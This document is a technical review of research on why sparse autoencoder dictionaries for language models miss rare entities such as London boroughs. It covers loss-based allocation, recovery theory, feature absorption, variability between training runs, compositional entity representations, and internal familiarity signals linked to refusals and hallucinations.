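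Researchers could separate the two frequencies by varying only the SAE's training data. They could train two SAEs of the same size on the same model, one with text like the pretraining data and one with many extra passages about the London boroughs. If more boroughs had latents in the second dictionary, the model must already have represented them in a way that an SAE can pick up, and their rarity in the SAE's data was at least part of why they were missing. If the extra passages made no difference, it would be more likely that the model has no separate features for the missing boroughs. Repeating each run from several random starting points would show whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

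### Coverage counts since 2024

A search for later work found no replication of the completeness study on an open model, and no count of how many people or places have a latent at different training frequencies. Researchers could run a better test on an open model such as OLMo-2, because they could count mentions in its actual pretraining data.

Widely used open dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* uses dictionaries with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and with 32,768 or 131,072 latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If the 1/N rule also holds for these models, and none of the latents are dead, the thresholds would be about 7,600 mentions per billion tokens for the larger size and 31,000 for the smaller. The dictionary with the London latent has only about 16,000 latents, so its threshold would be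 about 61,000.

By Chan and colleagues' counts, the OLMo-2 corpus mentions France 53,000 times per billion tokens, Brazil 17,000 times and Luxembourg 1,700 times, assuming it has about 4 trillion tokens. Luxembourg would be well above the threshold for all three of Anthropic's dictionaries, but well below it for an open dictionary with 131,072 latents. A replication with dictionaries of this size could therefore test the curve on countries and large cities, but it would reveal little about rare entities.

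The closest thing to a later count of people and places is the suppression test that Yona and colleagues ran on neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. China, Italy, California and Chicago failed the test, while the less famous Idaho, Cape Town and Kuala Lumpur passed. If neurons had a frequency threshold like the one for latents, we would expect China to pass before Idaho. But China may have failed only because the model has other ways to recall facts about it.

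Results for neurons may not carry over to latents. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, the best-matching neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Most latents are therefore not copies of single neurons, so an entity could have a latent without having a neuron, or the reverse.

Work outside language suggests that coverage counts also need a baseline. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to AlphaEarth embeddings, which describe places on Earth as lists of numbers. A class counts as covered if at least one unit distinguishes it from the others with a score of 0.60 or more, where 0.5 is chance. The SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes, but the individual numbers in the original embeddings covered 151. A high count alone is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found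 something new. Because 0.60 is a low threshold, the result doesn't show that the original numbers are as specific as latents.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in image models. The researchers compared latents with concepts that people had labelled in pictures, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Larger dictionaries matched the concepts more closely even when untrained, because the best match came from a larger pool of latents. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. The effect of dictionary size should be weaker in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the rater saw five latents whatever the size of the dictionary and the explanation had to name the concept. Running the same search on invented borough names would show how often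 the procedure produces false matches.

Klotz and colleagues also created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching latents changed as expected. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, even though they scored better on matching. For London, researchers could replace "Camden" with "Hackney" in otherwise identical sentences and check whether the Camden latent turns off and the Hackney latent turns on. This would show how many of the roughly 19 matched latents respond to the borough itself rather than to something that often appears with it.

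## Why a sparse dictionary leaves out rare entities

In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency a concept needed in order to have a latent was roughly inversely proportional to the number of alive latents. The training loss explains much of this pattern. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a latent for a rare entity hardly lowers it, even if the latent represents the entity perfectly.

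### What one latent is worth

Take a feature that occurs on a share p of tokens, always with the same strength a, and whose direction is at right angles to everything else in the activation. If no latent represents it, the reconstruction misses a vector of length a each time the feature occurs, which adds a² to the squared error. A latent with the right direction (of length 1) and activity f changes the loss on those tokens to

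(a − f)² + λf

The first term is the remaining error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Their sum is smallest when f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Each time the feature occurs, the latent therefore saves

a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

On average over all tokens, it lowers the loss by

p(a − λ/2)²

If a feature's strength a is below λ/2, the latent's best activity is zero and it does not reduce the loss. With λ = 0.2, a latent for a feature of strength 1 reduces the loss by 0.81 per occurrence, while one for a feature of strength 0.5 reduces it by 0.16. A TopK dictionary has no penalty, so the latent reduces the loss by pa², minus the reduction that the latent it displaces from the top k would have provided.

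In the Claude 3 Sonnet measurements, an entity's frequency in the SAE's training text varies together with its frequency in the pretraining text. The formula separates the two, since rarity in the SAE's training text lowers p, while rarity in the pretraining text may lower a.

When a dictionary has a limited number of latents, training puts them where they reduce error most, which is often on a common feature that the dictionary already covers. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 1,000, and one more latent would remove a further 0.1% of a unit error. That latent would reduce error by an average of 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, per token. A latent for an entity of strength 1 that occurs once per billion tokens would reduce it by at most one billionth. The first reduction is a thousand times larger, although a researcher would barely notice the refinement. To match it, a new entity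 of the same strength would have to occur at least 1,000 times per billion tokens.

The same imbalance affects how researchers judge a finished dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) shows, using artificial data with Zipfian frequencies, that the overall squared error can be low even when the SAE reconstructs rare features poorly. An error measure that weights every feature equally was a much better guide to whether separate training runs produced the same dictionary.

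### How latents spread over features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, extend this comparison to a whole dictionary. They treat training as a problem of allocation. If nᵢ latents serve feature i, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when the feature occurs, the best dictionary of N latents minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

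The model assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that different features are orthogonal, but neither assumption holds exactly in real dictionaries.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. When a feature is present, its first latent lowers the loss from 1 to λ, so that latent reduces the expected loss by p(1 − λ). Further latents for the same feature add nothing. (The formula above gives λ²/4 more per occurrence, because it lets the latent be slightly less active than the feature.) The best dictionary therefore covers exactly the N most frequent features, which is consistent with the order in which larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet picked up concepts.

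Some features, such as the days of the week, which certain models arrange in a circle, need more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss, because each could cover a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of latents. If such a feature is common, an extra latent for it may lower the loss more than a latent for a rare entity would.

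How much this matters depends on two exponents. Suppose the frequency of the feature at rank i falls as i^(−α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents represent it. The paper's notation for the first exponent is 1 + α. If β is greater than α − 1, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N, the number of latents in the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/α). With α = 1.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents covers only five times as many features.

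Michaud and colleagues also simulated a dictionary in which only the most frequent feature has a gradual loss curve and every other feature needs a single latent. With α = 1.5 and β far below 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all represented the most frequent feature.

In a rough calculation with β = 0.05, adding one more latent to the 97 million already representing the most common feature still removes about two ten-billionths of that feature's original loss. The three-millionth feature is about 5 billion times rarer, so covering it reduces the loss by about the same amount. Covering any rarer feature reduces the loss by less than adding another latent for the most common one.

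Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. They found β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But real features also vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the origin. When the artificial data varied in this way, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against extreme crowding.

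The evidence on α is harder to interpret. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two open dictionaries for Gemma 2 by how often they are active, and found that the frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They infer that α, as defined here, would be about 1.5 to 1.7 if each latent stood for one feature. By their own formula, however, α would then equal the measured exponents, which are below 1, and crowding would not occur.

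If many latents covered one small region, they would point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma dictionaries do. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with an almost identical neighbour, but in the one that the team examined, those neighbours never activated over more than 250 million tokens.

The measured threshold for Claude 3 Sonnet does not settle the question either, because the allocation model predicts a threshold close to 1/N both when α is near 1 without crowding and when α is larger with severe crowding. Severe crowding seems unlikely given the other evidence, but milder crowding certainly occurs, since the largest dictionary has eleven latents for San Francisco and none for some London boroughs.

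### The recovery principle

The allocation model assumes that latents line up with features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask when a dictionary that is too small will find true features. They assume that a model builds each activation from at most K of M fixed directions, which they call atoms. If the activations contain varied enough combinations of atoms, the set of atoms is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some activations.

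An SAE with m latents, where m is less than M, cannot represent every atom. Peng and colleagues define the tail mass T(m) as the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most frequent. Their recovery principle states that the dictionary recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on neither m nor M. The tail mass sets the scale of the error that the dictionary cannot avoid. If an atom is much more frequent than this, a dictionary that misrepresents it will have a clearly worse loss than the best possible one. If the atom is rarer, the loss may hardly change.

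The theorem applies to a dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and whose limit on active latents is correct. It also requires that no atom always occurs with another, although Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for hierarchies, such as cats and dogs among pets.

For frequencies that fall as i^(−1.5), the guarantee is modest. Taking the most frequent atom's frequency as 1, the tail mass is approximately

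T(m) ≈ ∫ₘ^∞ x^(−1.5) dx = 2/√m

An atom of rank i then meets the condition if i^(−1.5) ≥ 2C/√m, which means

i ≤ (2C)^(−2/3) · m^(1/3)

The number of guaranteed atoms therefore grows as the cube root of the dictionary's size. For 131,072 latents, m^(1/3) is about 51, and for 34 million it is only about 320.

Under Zipf's law, where α = 1, the theorem may guarantee nothing. If there are a billion atoms, those beyond the first 131,072 have a combined frequency about nine times that of the most frequent atom.

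Peng and colleagues say that their bound is not tight. It holds for any dictionary with a low enough loss and does not use the structure of the best ones. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the bound guarantees. The theorem supports the idea that dictionaries recover frequent atoms first, but it sets no upper limit on how many rare ones they can recover.

Rarity alone does not, in principle, prevent an SAE from learning a feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, under some conditions on how the feature directions overlap, the true features minimise an SAE's loss if all of them are extremely sparse and the dictionary has at least one latent for each. The theorem does not cover smaller dictionaries, and training may not reach the solution that minimises the loss.

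### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Such models turn a whole text into one vector, which a search engine, for instance, can use to find related texts. They do not generate text. Peng and colleagues describe residual streams as a natural next place to test the theory.

The team trained nine dictionaries for each model, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. Latents in two dictionaries counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. In those with 32,768 latents, the shares were 48% and 39%.

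Frequent latents were more likely to persist. In the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, and the shared latents were likewise mostly frequent in both collections. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15% overlap.

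In a further test using known categories, the team asked the embedding model questions such as "what country is [city] in" for 69,182 cities and looked for the single latent that best identified each country's cities. They did the same for continents, and for groups of species from kingdom down to genus. Average F1, which combines precision and recall, generally improved with dictionary size and was highest at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

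These scores are for countries, continents and groups of species, so they do not show whether any single city or species has a latent. The team also left out countries with fewer than 100 cities on the list and groups with fewer than 100 species. Prompt wording also mattered, since no dictionary could reliably identify continents when the prompt did not ask about them.

In examples the team selected from the largest Gemini dictionary, John Coltrane and Miles Davis each have their own latent, while the country singers Pam Tillis, Patty Loveless, Suzy Bogguss and Kathy Mattea share one. Several varieties of potato share another. This is consistent with more frequent entities getting their own latents first, but a few selected examples cannot establish the pattern.

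### Learning from few examples

Training may fail to produce a latent even when that latent would be worth having. At each training step, the SAE's parameters move along a gradient averaged over a batch of activations. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, show that for an isolated feature, the average gradient on the decoder direction is proportional to the feature's frequency. If two latents are equally far from the right directions, but one represents a feature that is a thousand times rarer, that latent moves a thousand times more slowly.

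With plain gradient descent, the error in a feature's learned direction shrinks approximately as e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate, p is the feature's frequency and t is the training time. If the frequency of the i-th most common of K features is proportional to i^(−α), the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least K^α times as long to learn as the fastest. Under Zipf's law (α = 1), that is at least 16,384 times as long for 16,384 features. Most SAEs use Adam, an optimiser that enlarges the steps for parameters with small gradients. In a simplified analysis of Adam, Vafaii and colleagues still find a factor of at least K^(α/2), or 128 in this case.

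SAEs were trained on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations in which feature frequencies are Zipfian by default. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for every feature in the data. Standard SAEs were still worse at detecting the rarest quarter of the features than a method designed to compensate for rarity, and a shortage of latents cannot explain that difference.

Rare names also provide few training examples. Google trained its larger open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 8 billion tokens, in which a name that occurs once per billion tokens appears about eight times. A latent can learn from these occurrences only if it is active on them. When it is inactive, its ReLU has zero slope and it adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss gives it no gradient. A latent that becomes inactive on all texts can therefore remain dead unless the researchers intervene.

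Dead latents are evidence that capacity is not the only problem. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 22 million latents that Anthropic counted as dead because they never activated on its test sample. Some may respond to names too rare to appear in that sample, but if even a small fraction were unused, the dictionary had more than enough latents for the missing London boroughs and training failed to use them.

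### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary uses some of its extra latents for combinations of features that a smaller one already represents, rather than for rarer features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with pictures of coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, two of which are active on each picture. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because only one latent is active on each picture.

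The same calculation applies to entities. Suppose a mention of Camden activates two orthogonal features, "London borough" and "Camden", each with strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points midway between them needs an activity of √2 to give the same reconstruction, so its penalty is only about 1.4λ. The SAE may therefore learn a combined latent for Camden and leave the general borough latent inactive on those mentions, even though Camden is a borough. This is called absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* gives the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

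Peng and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption are typical of dictionaries of intermediate size. In their example, a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats:

- With one latent for the whole family, its direction is mostly "pet", and it is active on every text about a dog or a cat.
- With two latents, one combines "pet" with "dog" and the other combines "pet" with "cat". No latent is active on all pets.
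- With three latents, the dictionary can represent all three atoms separately.

They found this sequence in the Gemini dictionaries for words that begin with "a". With 512 latents, one latent was active on 88–100% of the words in each of the "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" groups. With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active on all the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the words in the other groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active on 93–100% of the words in each group, alongside separate latents for the four groups.

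When the team allowed 128 active latents per text in the smaller dictionaries too, the general latent did not disappear at intermediate sizes. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore be the main cause of splitting. Peng and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's dictionaries was too high. If so, a lower penalty might free some latents that now represent combinations of common features, though nobody has tested whether they would then represent rare entities.

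### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Chance in training affects large dictionaries and rare latents more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two dictionaries with 131,072 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Among the nine smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the latents that fired most often had a counterpart in every run, while the rarest had no counterpart. But many unmatched latents were more active than the typical shared one. Many also had clear meanings, so a single run misses latents that researchers could interpret.

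Peng and colleagues found the same decline with size when they trained Gemini dictionaries from two starting points.

| Latents in each dictionary | Latents with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

More training data may reduce the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers three language models and four types of SAE, reports that the number of latents that reappear across runs keeps growing substantially with more training data. Measures of how well an SAE functions don't follow the same pattern, so a dictionary can perform well before its latents are reproducible.

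Two runs that learn the same directions may still use them differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents on the same input. In the paper's tests on Pythia 160M, the matched directions of two TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only 40% of the latents active in either dictionary on a given token were active in both.

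Allowing latents to have negative activity raised this overlap to 63%. A more powerful encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions but lowered the overlap to 38%. A search for an entity could therefore fail in one run even if that run's dictionary contains nearly the same direction that represented the entity in another run.

### Canonical units or atoms

These results make some researchers doubt that there is a fixed list of features to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Its first experiment moved latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents duplicated what was already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

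In the second experiment, an SAE was trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The direction of a latent for Einstein was approximately a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The paper concludes that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, since a larger dictionary is unlikely to give a canonical set of latents. On this view, a dictionary may lack a latent for Camden because of how it divides up the activations, and not because it missed an entry in a list that the model itself has.

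The atomic theory could also explain these results. If it is right, a dictionary with too few latents should be incomplete, and the rarest latents should be the least stable. The table above fits this: as dictionaries grow, the share of latents that match falls, while the number that match rises from 470 to almost 18,000. Combined directions should also separate in larger dictionaries. Among Gemini latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072.

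This evidence is limited because Peng and colleagues have no independent list of atoms. They use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins when they break down smaller dictionaries, but a still larger dictionary might split those latents as well. The theory also assumes that the model builds its activations from a fixed set of directions, and the tests are on embedding models.

The two views also explain Einstein's latent differently. According to the atomic theory, it could be a mixture of an atom for Einstein and atoms for his attributes, which a large enough dictionary would separate. But the model might have no atom for Einstein and represent him only as a combination of his attributes. Breaking down the latent's direction can distinguish between these possibilities only if it shows whether anything specific to Einstein remains after his attributes are accounted for.

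## Representing an entity without a feature of its own

A model can represent an entity without a separate feature for it if a combination of more general features identifies it. Templeton and colleagues give New York City as an example. If Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, the two together would specify the city. A search for a latent specific to New York City would then fail, although the activations would contain enough information to identify the city.

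The features have to be fairly exact for this to work. Buffalo, the state's second-largest city, isn't a capital either, so the combination identifies New York City only if "large" excludes a city of about 280,000 people.

### How many entities shared features could distinguish

Suppose a model has 300 shared features and activates exactly k of them for each entity. The number of possible combinations is 300! / (k! (300 − k)!), which grows quickly with k.

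| Features active at once (k) | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 44,850 |
| 3 | 4.5 million |
| 4 | 331 million |
| 5 | 19.6 billion |

English Wikipedia has more than 7 million entities, so four active features would be enough to give each one a unique combination, with many combinations left over.

However, most of these combinations describe nothing real, such as a river that is a Nobel laureate, and many real entities share the same combination, as thousands of small farming villages in Poland do. To tell the 32 London boroughs apart, a model would need at least five more yes-or-no features (2⁵ = 32), and five would be enough only if each feature halved every group formed by the previous ones. Some general attributes do separate the boroughs, such as being in outer London or south of the Thames, but there are few of them.

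The model still has to store which features each name should activate. Picking one of 331 million combinations takes about 28 bits, so 7 million entities would need about 25 megabytes, which is little for a model with billions of parameters. Learning a rare entity's combination from a few mentions is probably harder. Shared features might help, because when a passage calls an unfamiliar place a village in Poland, the model would only have to link the name to features it already has.

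The count therefore shows that composition is possible, but not that models use it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer, each subject's vector became roughly a sum of attribute vectors, which shows that training can produce composition.

### Changing one attribute at a time

If a model builds its representation of a city from separate attributes, researchers should be able to change one attribute without changing the others. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for this. Its attributes for cities are country, continent, latitude, longitude, language and time zone. The dataset contains 122 latitudes and 317 longitudes, which give nearly 39,000 pairs. These pairs could distinguish many large cities, but not the London boroughs, which all lie within half a degree of latitude.

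*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL with two scores. The cause score measures how well an intervention on selected latents changes the intended attribute, and the isolation score measures how well the other attributes stay the same. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the example of making a model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French. The new type of SAE proposed in that paper scored 0.65 on isolation, higher than the SAEs it was compared with, so even the best of them was well short of perfect isolation.

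Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give more detailed results for an older and much smaller model. They ran GPT-2 small on one city, such as Tokyo, and copied the values of selected latents into a run on another, such as Toronto. If the latents represent only the country, the model should now place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They trained a mask to select the latents and, for comparison, did the same with single coordinates of the residual stream. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the residual stream specifically for this task. The table shows the results after the first layer.

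| Units | Country changed as intended | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Single coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Best of three other SAEs | 86% | 33% | 59% |

An average of just over 70% probably means that the method hardly separated the two attributes. The mask selected 89% of the coordinates, so the intervention replaced most of the vector. Replacing all of it would change the country every time and keep the continent correct whenever both cities were on the same one. If 45% of the pairs shared a continent, the average would be about 72%.

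The DAS result suggests that GPT-2 small represents country and continent separately, and that the SAEs failed to find this structure. But the test used only 40 cities, all with single-token names, and split the pairs of cities at random, so most test cities also appeared in training. With 768 dimensions available, DAS may have fitted these 40 cities without finding a general representation of countries. The part it assigned to country also took up 76% of the dimensions, which is far from a single shared feature.

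Chaudhary and Geiger kept only cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could correctly predict. Their results therefore don't show whether the model represents little-known cities in the same way.

### Assembling a name from its tokens

Early layers merge a name into its last token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) cites work in which information about the Space Needle collects at the token "le". Perhaps this happens because a model cannot interpret a name before it is complete. When the model reads "The Space", it cannot yet add information about Seattle, because the next word might be "Station" instead of "Needle".

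*Patchscopes* (2024) traces this process across layers by having the model generate a description of what the hidden state represents at each one. In the paper's example, descriptions from later layers reflect more of the name's tokens.

For rare names, the process is often incomplete. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, the best models could write out at most 65% of names from the last token alone, and a name's frequency mattered more than its number of tokens. Phi-2 wrote out 64% of names this way, and 93% when it was also given the original text.

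A model can handle a rare name without compressing it into one vector, because attention lets later layers use information from the earlier tokens. For example, the model's representation of Mandelbrot may be spread over "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". If the activation at the last token doesn't contain enough information to distinguish this name from others, no latent at that position can be specific to Mandelbrot, however large the dictionary is.

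The same paper concludes that models have mechanisms specifically for entities, because Phi-2 could recover only 9% of random three-token sequences from their last token. Frequency may explain part of the gap between names and random sequences, since many random sequences are probably rarer than the names of countries and well-known people. Length may also contribute, since 13% of the names had only one token. A better control would match the sequences to the names in frequency and length.

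*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tests whether different mentions of the same entity have similar representations. Five models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall, and information about entities was concentrated in a few dimensions of the early layers. The low dimensionality would be consistent with a model that represents entities by combining shared features, but superposition can also fit many separate entity features into a few dimensions.

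### Features for known and unknown names

Some shared features indicate how familiar a name is. To find the "known" and "unknown" latents in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the share of known and of unknown names on which each latent was active. The difference is the latent's separation score:

s = f(known) − f(unknown)

A latent that is active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players, the difference between the two shares. If it scores only 0.3 for songs, it is less general. They therefore ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity (players, films, songs and cities) and selected the top one. They found the "unknown" latent in the same way, with the two shares reversed. The best latents were in the middle layers. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latents were more active and the "known"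 latents less active, as expected.

To make the chat version of the smallest model refuse questions, the team added a multiple of the "unknown" latent's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. A vector that large could disrupt the model in other ways, but the team also tried random latents at the same strength for comparison.

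A second experiment avoids the problem of strength. The team changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and the model then refused much less often. Adding the "known" direction had a smaller effect, but it could still turn a refusal into a made-up answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

The latents also influence recall. The attention heads that extract an entity's attributes attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction to a known name made these heads attend to it less. An unfamiliar name may therefore make it harder for a model to use whatever it has stored about the entity. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

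Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reached a related conclusion in 2025 by tracing how features influence one another. According to *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), they found features for a known answer that can cause a model to make things up when mistakenly activated. The Wilson Brown experiment deliberately produces the same kind of error.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

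Ferrando and colleagues divided entities by whether the model could answer questions about them. Brzezinka instead used four Polish language models called Bielik to compare three kinds of names: those of famous people and places, those of real but obscure ones, and invented names that sound Polish. The comparison included 42 names of each kind for athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's MLP neurons is at the end of the question. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the total is

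pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and the effective number of active neurons is 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ². Four equally active neurons count as four. If one of them has 85% of the total and the others 5% each, they count as only about 1.4. A second measure used the entropy of the same shares.

The table gives the results for athletes. Separation is the chance that the measure correctly orders a random pair of names, one of each kind, so 0.5 means no separation. The last two columns give the number of famous athletes, out of 42, for whom all five of a model's answers were correct, first under a strict standard and then under one that allows harmless omissions.

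| Parameters | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented | Correct (strict) | Correct (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 | 33 |

The models' internal representations of obscure athletes are much closer to those of invented athletes than to those of famous ones. The figures in the third column are also weaker evidence than they look, because each is the best result from many layers. When Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels of famous and invented names, the best layer's score had a 95th percentile of 0.70 to 0.71, so the smallest model's 0.70 could be due to chance. The two larger models seem to distinguish obscure from invented athletes, but they may be responding to the spelling of the names, since the number of tokens in a name alone gave a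 separation of 0.64 for these models.

Familiarity is also a poor predictor of accuracy. The smallest model separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, but under the strict standard it answered consistently and correctly about none of the famous ones. Within the famous group, no internal measure reliably distinguished the athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The models also made hardly any use of the familiarity signal in their answers. Of 2,520 answers about athletes of all three kinds, two were refusals and one was hedged.

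### Errors about popular subjects

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* offers an explanation for why a model can make errors about familiar entities. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together may correctly generate the claim that he taught law there, but the same association may lead it to generate the false claim that he was born there. The paper calls such errors associated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations don't come from a learned association, as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston generates the claim that she was born in Portland.

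To distinguish the two, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. In Llama 3 8B, the mix changed sharply with the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
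|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore make up about 29% of all errors on the most popular subjects, but only about 1% on the least popular.

The researchers then trained probes to detect errors from the model's internal states. The best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.69 for associated errors. Page views alone scored 0.87 for unassociated errors and 0.48 for associated ones. So a probe that seems to detect errors may mostly detect unpopular subjects.

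Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, because the researchers counted an error as associated only if it depended on attention to the name more than the average correct answer did. The researchers acknowledge this, but report that corrupting the representation of the name itself also strongly affected both groups.

A training experiment gives further support. After the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

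### Invented concepts as stand-ins for rare ones

Models' behavior when asked about rare entities also suggests that they hardly distinguish these entities from invented ones. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those that never occur in Dolma, a public corpus of over 2 trillion tokens.

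They then compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common concepts. Rare concepts had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.322 with those for common ones. The reasons given for declining were also similar for invented and rare concepts. For common concepts, the reason was more often that the concept exists but the question doesn't apply to it.

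The rates can differ even when they are highly correlated, and similar answers don't prove similar internal states. Models also differ in how often they decline. Over the full benchmark, Gemma 3 12B answered 73% of questions about things that don't exist, while Llama 3.1 8B answered only 7%. The wording of the question also affects the result. Six widely used models wrongly said that an invented concept existed 16% of the time when asked whether it did, but explained its meaning 33% of the time when asked what it meant. A model's failure to decline is therefore poor evidence that it has learned about a concept.

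### Reading a familiarity signal for a rare entity

If a model's internal state marks an obscure person's name as familiar, the name, or something close to it, probably appeared many times in the training data. But those texts may have been about someone else. An unknown musician called Michael Jordan would look familiar because of the basketball player. Even when the texts were about the right person, the familiarity signal doesn't show which facts the model has stored.

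A model's failure to recognize a name is also weak evidence that it has stored nothing about the entity. Ferrando and colleagues chose their "unknown" latent because it was active for entities whose attributes Gemma 2 failed to recall, but models can encode facts that they cannot recall. The latent might therefore be active for a village whose province the model could supply if it saw the right passage.

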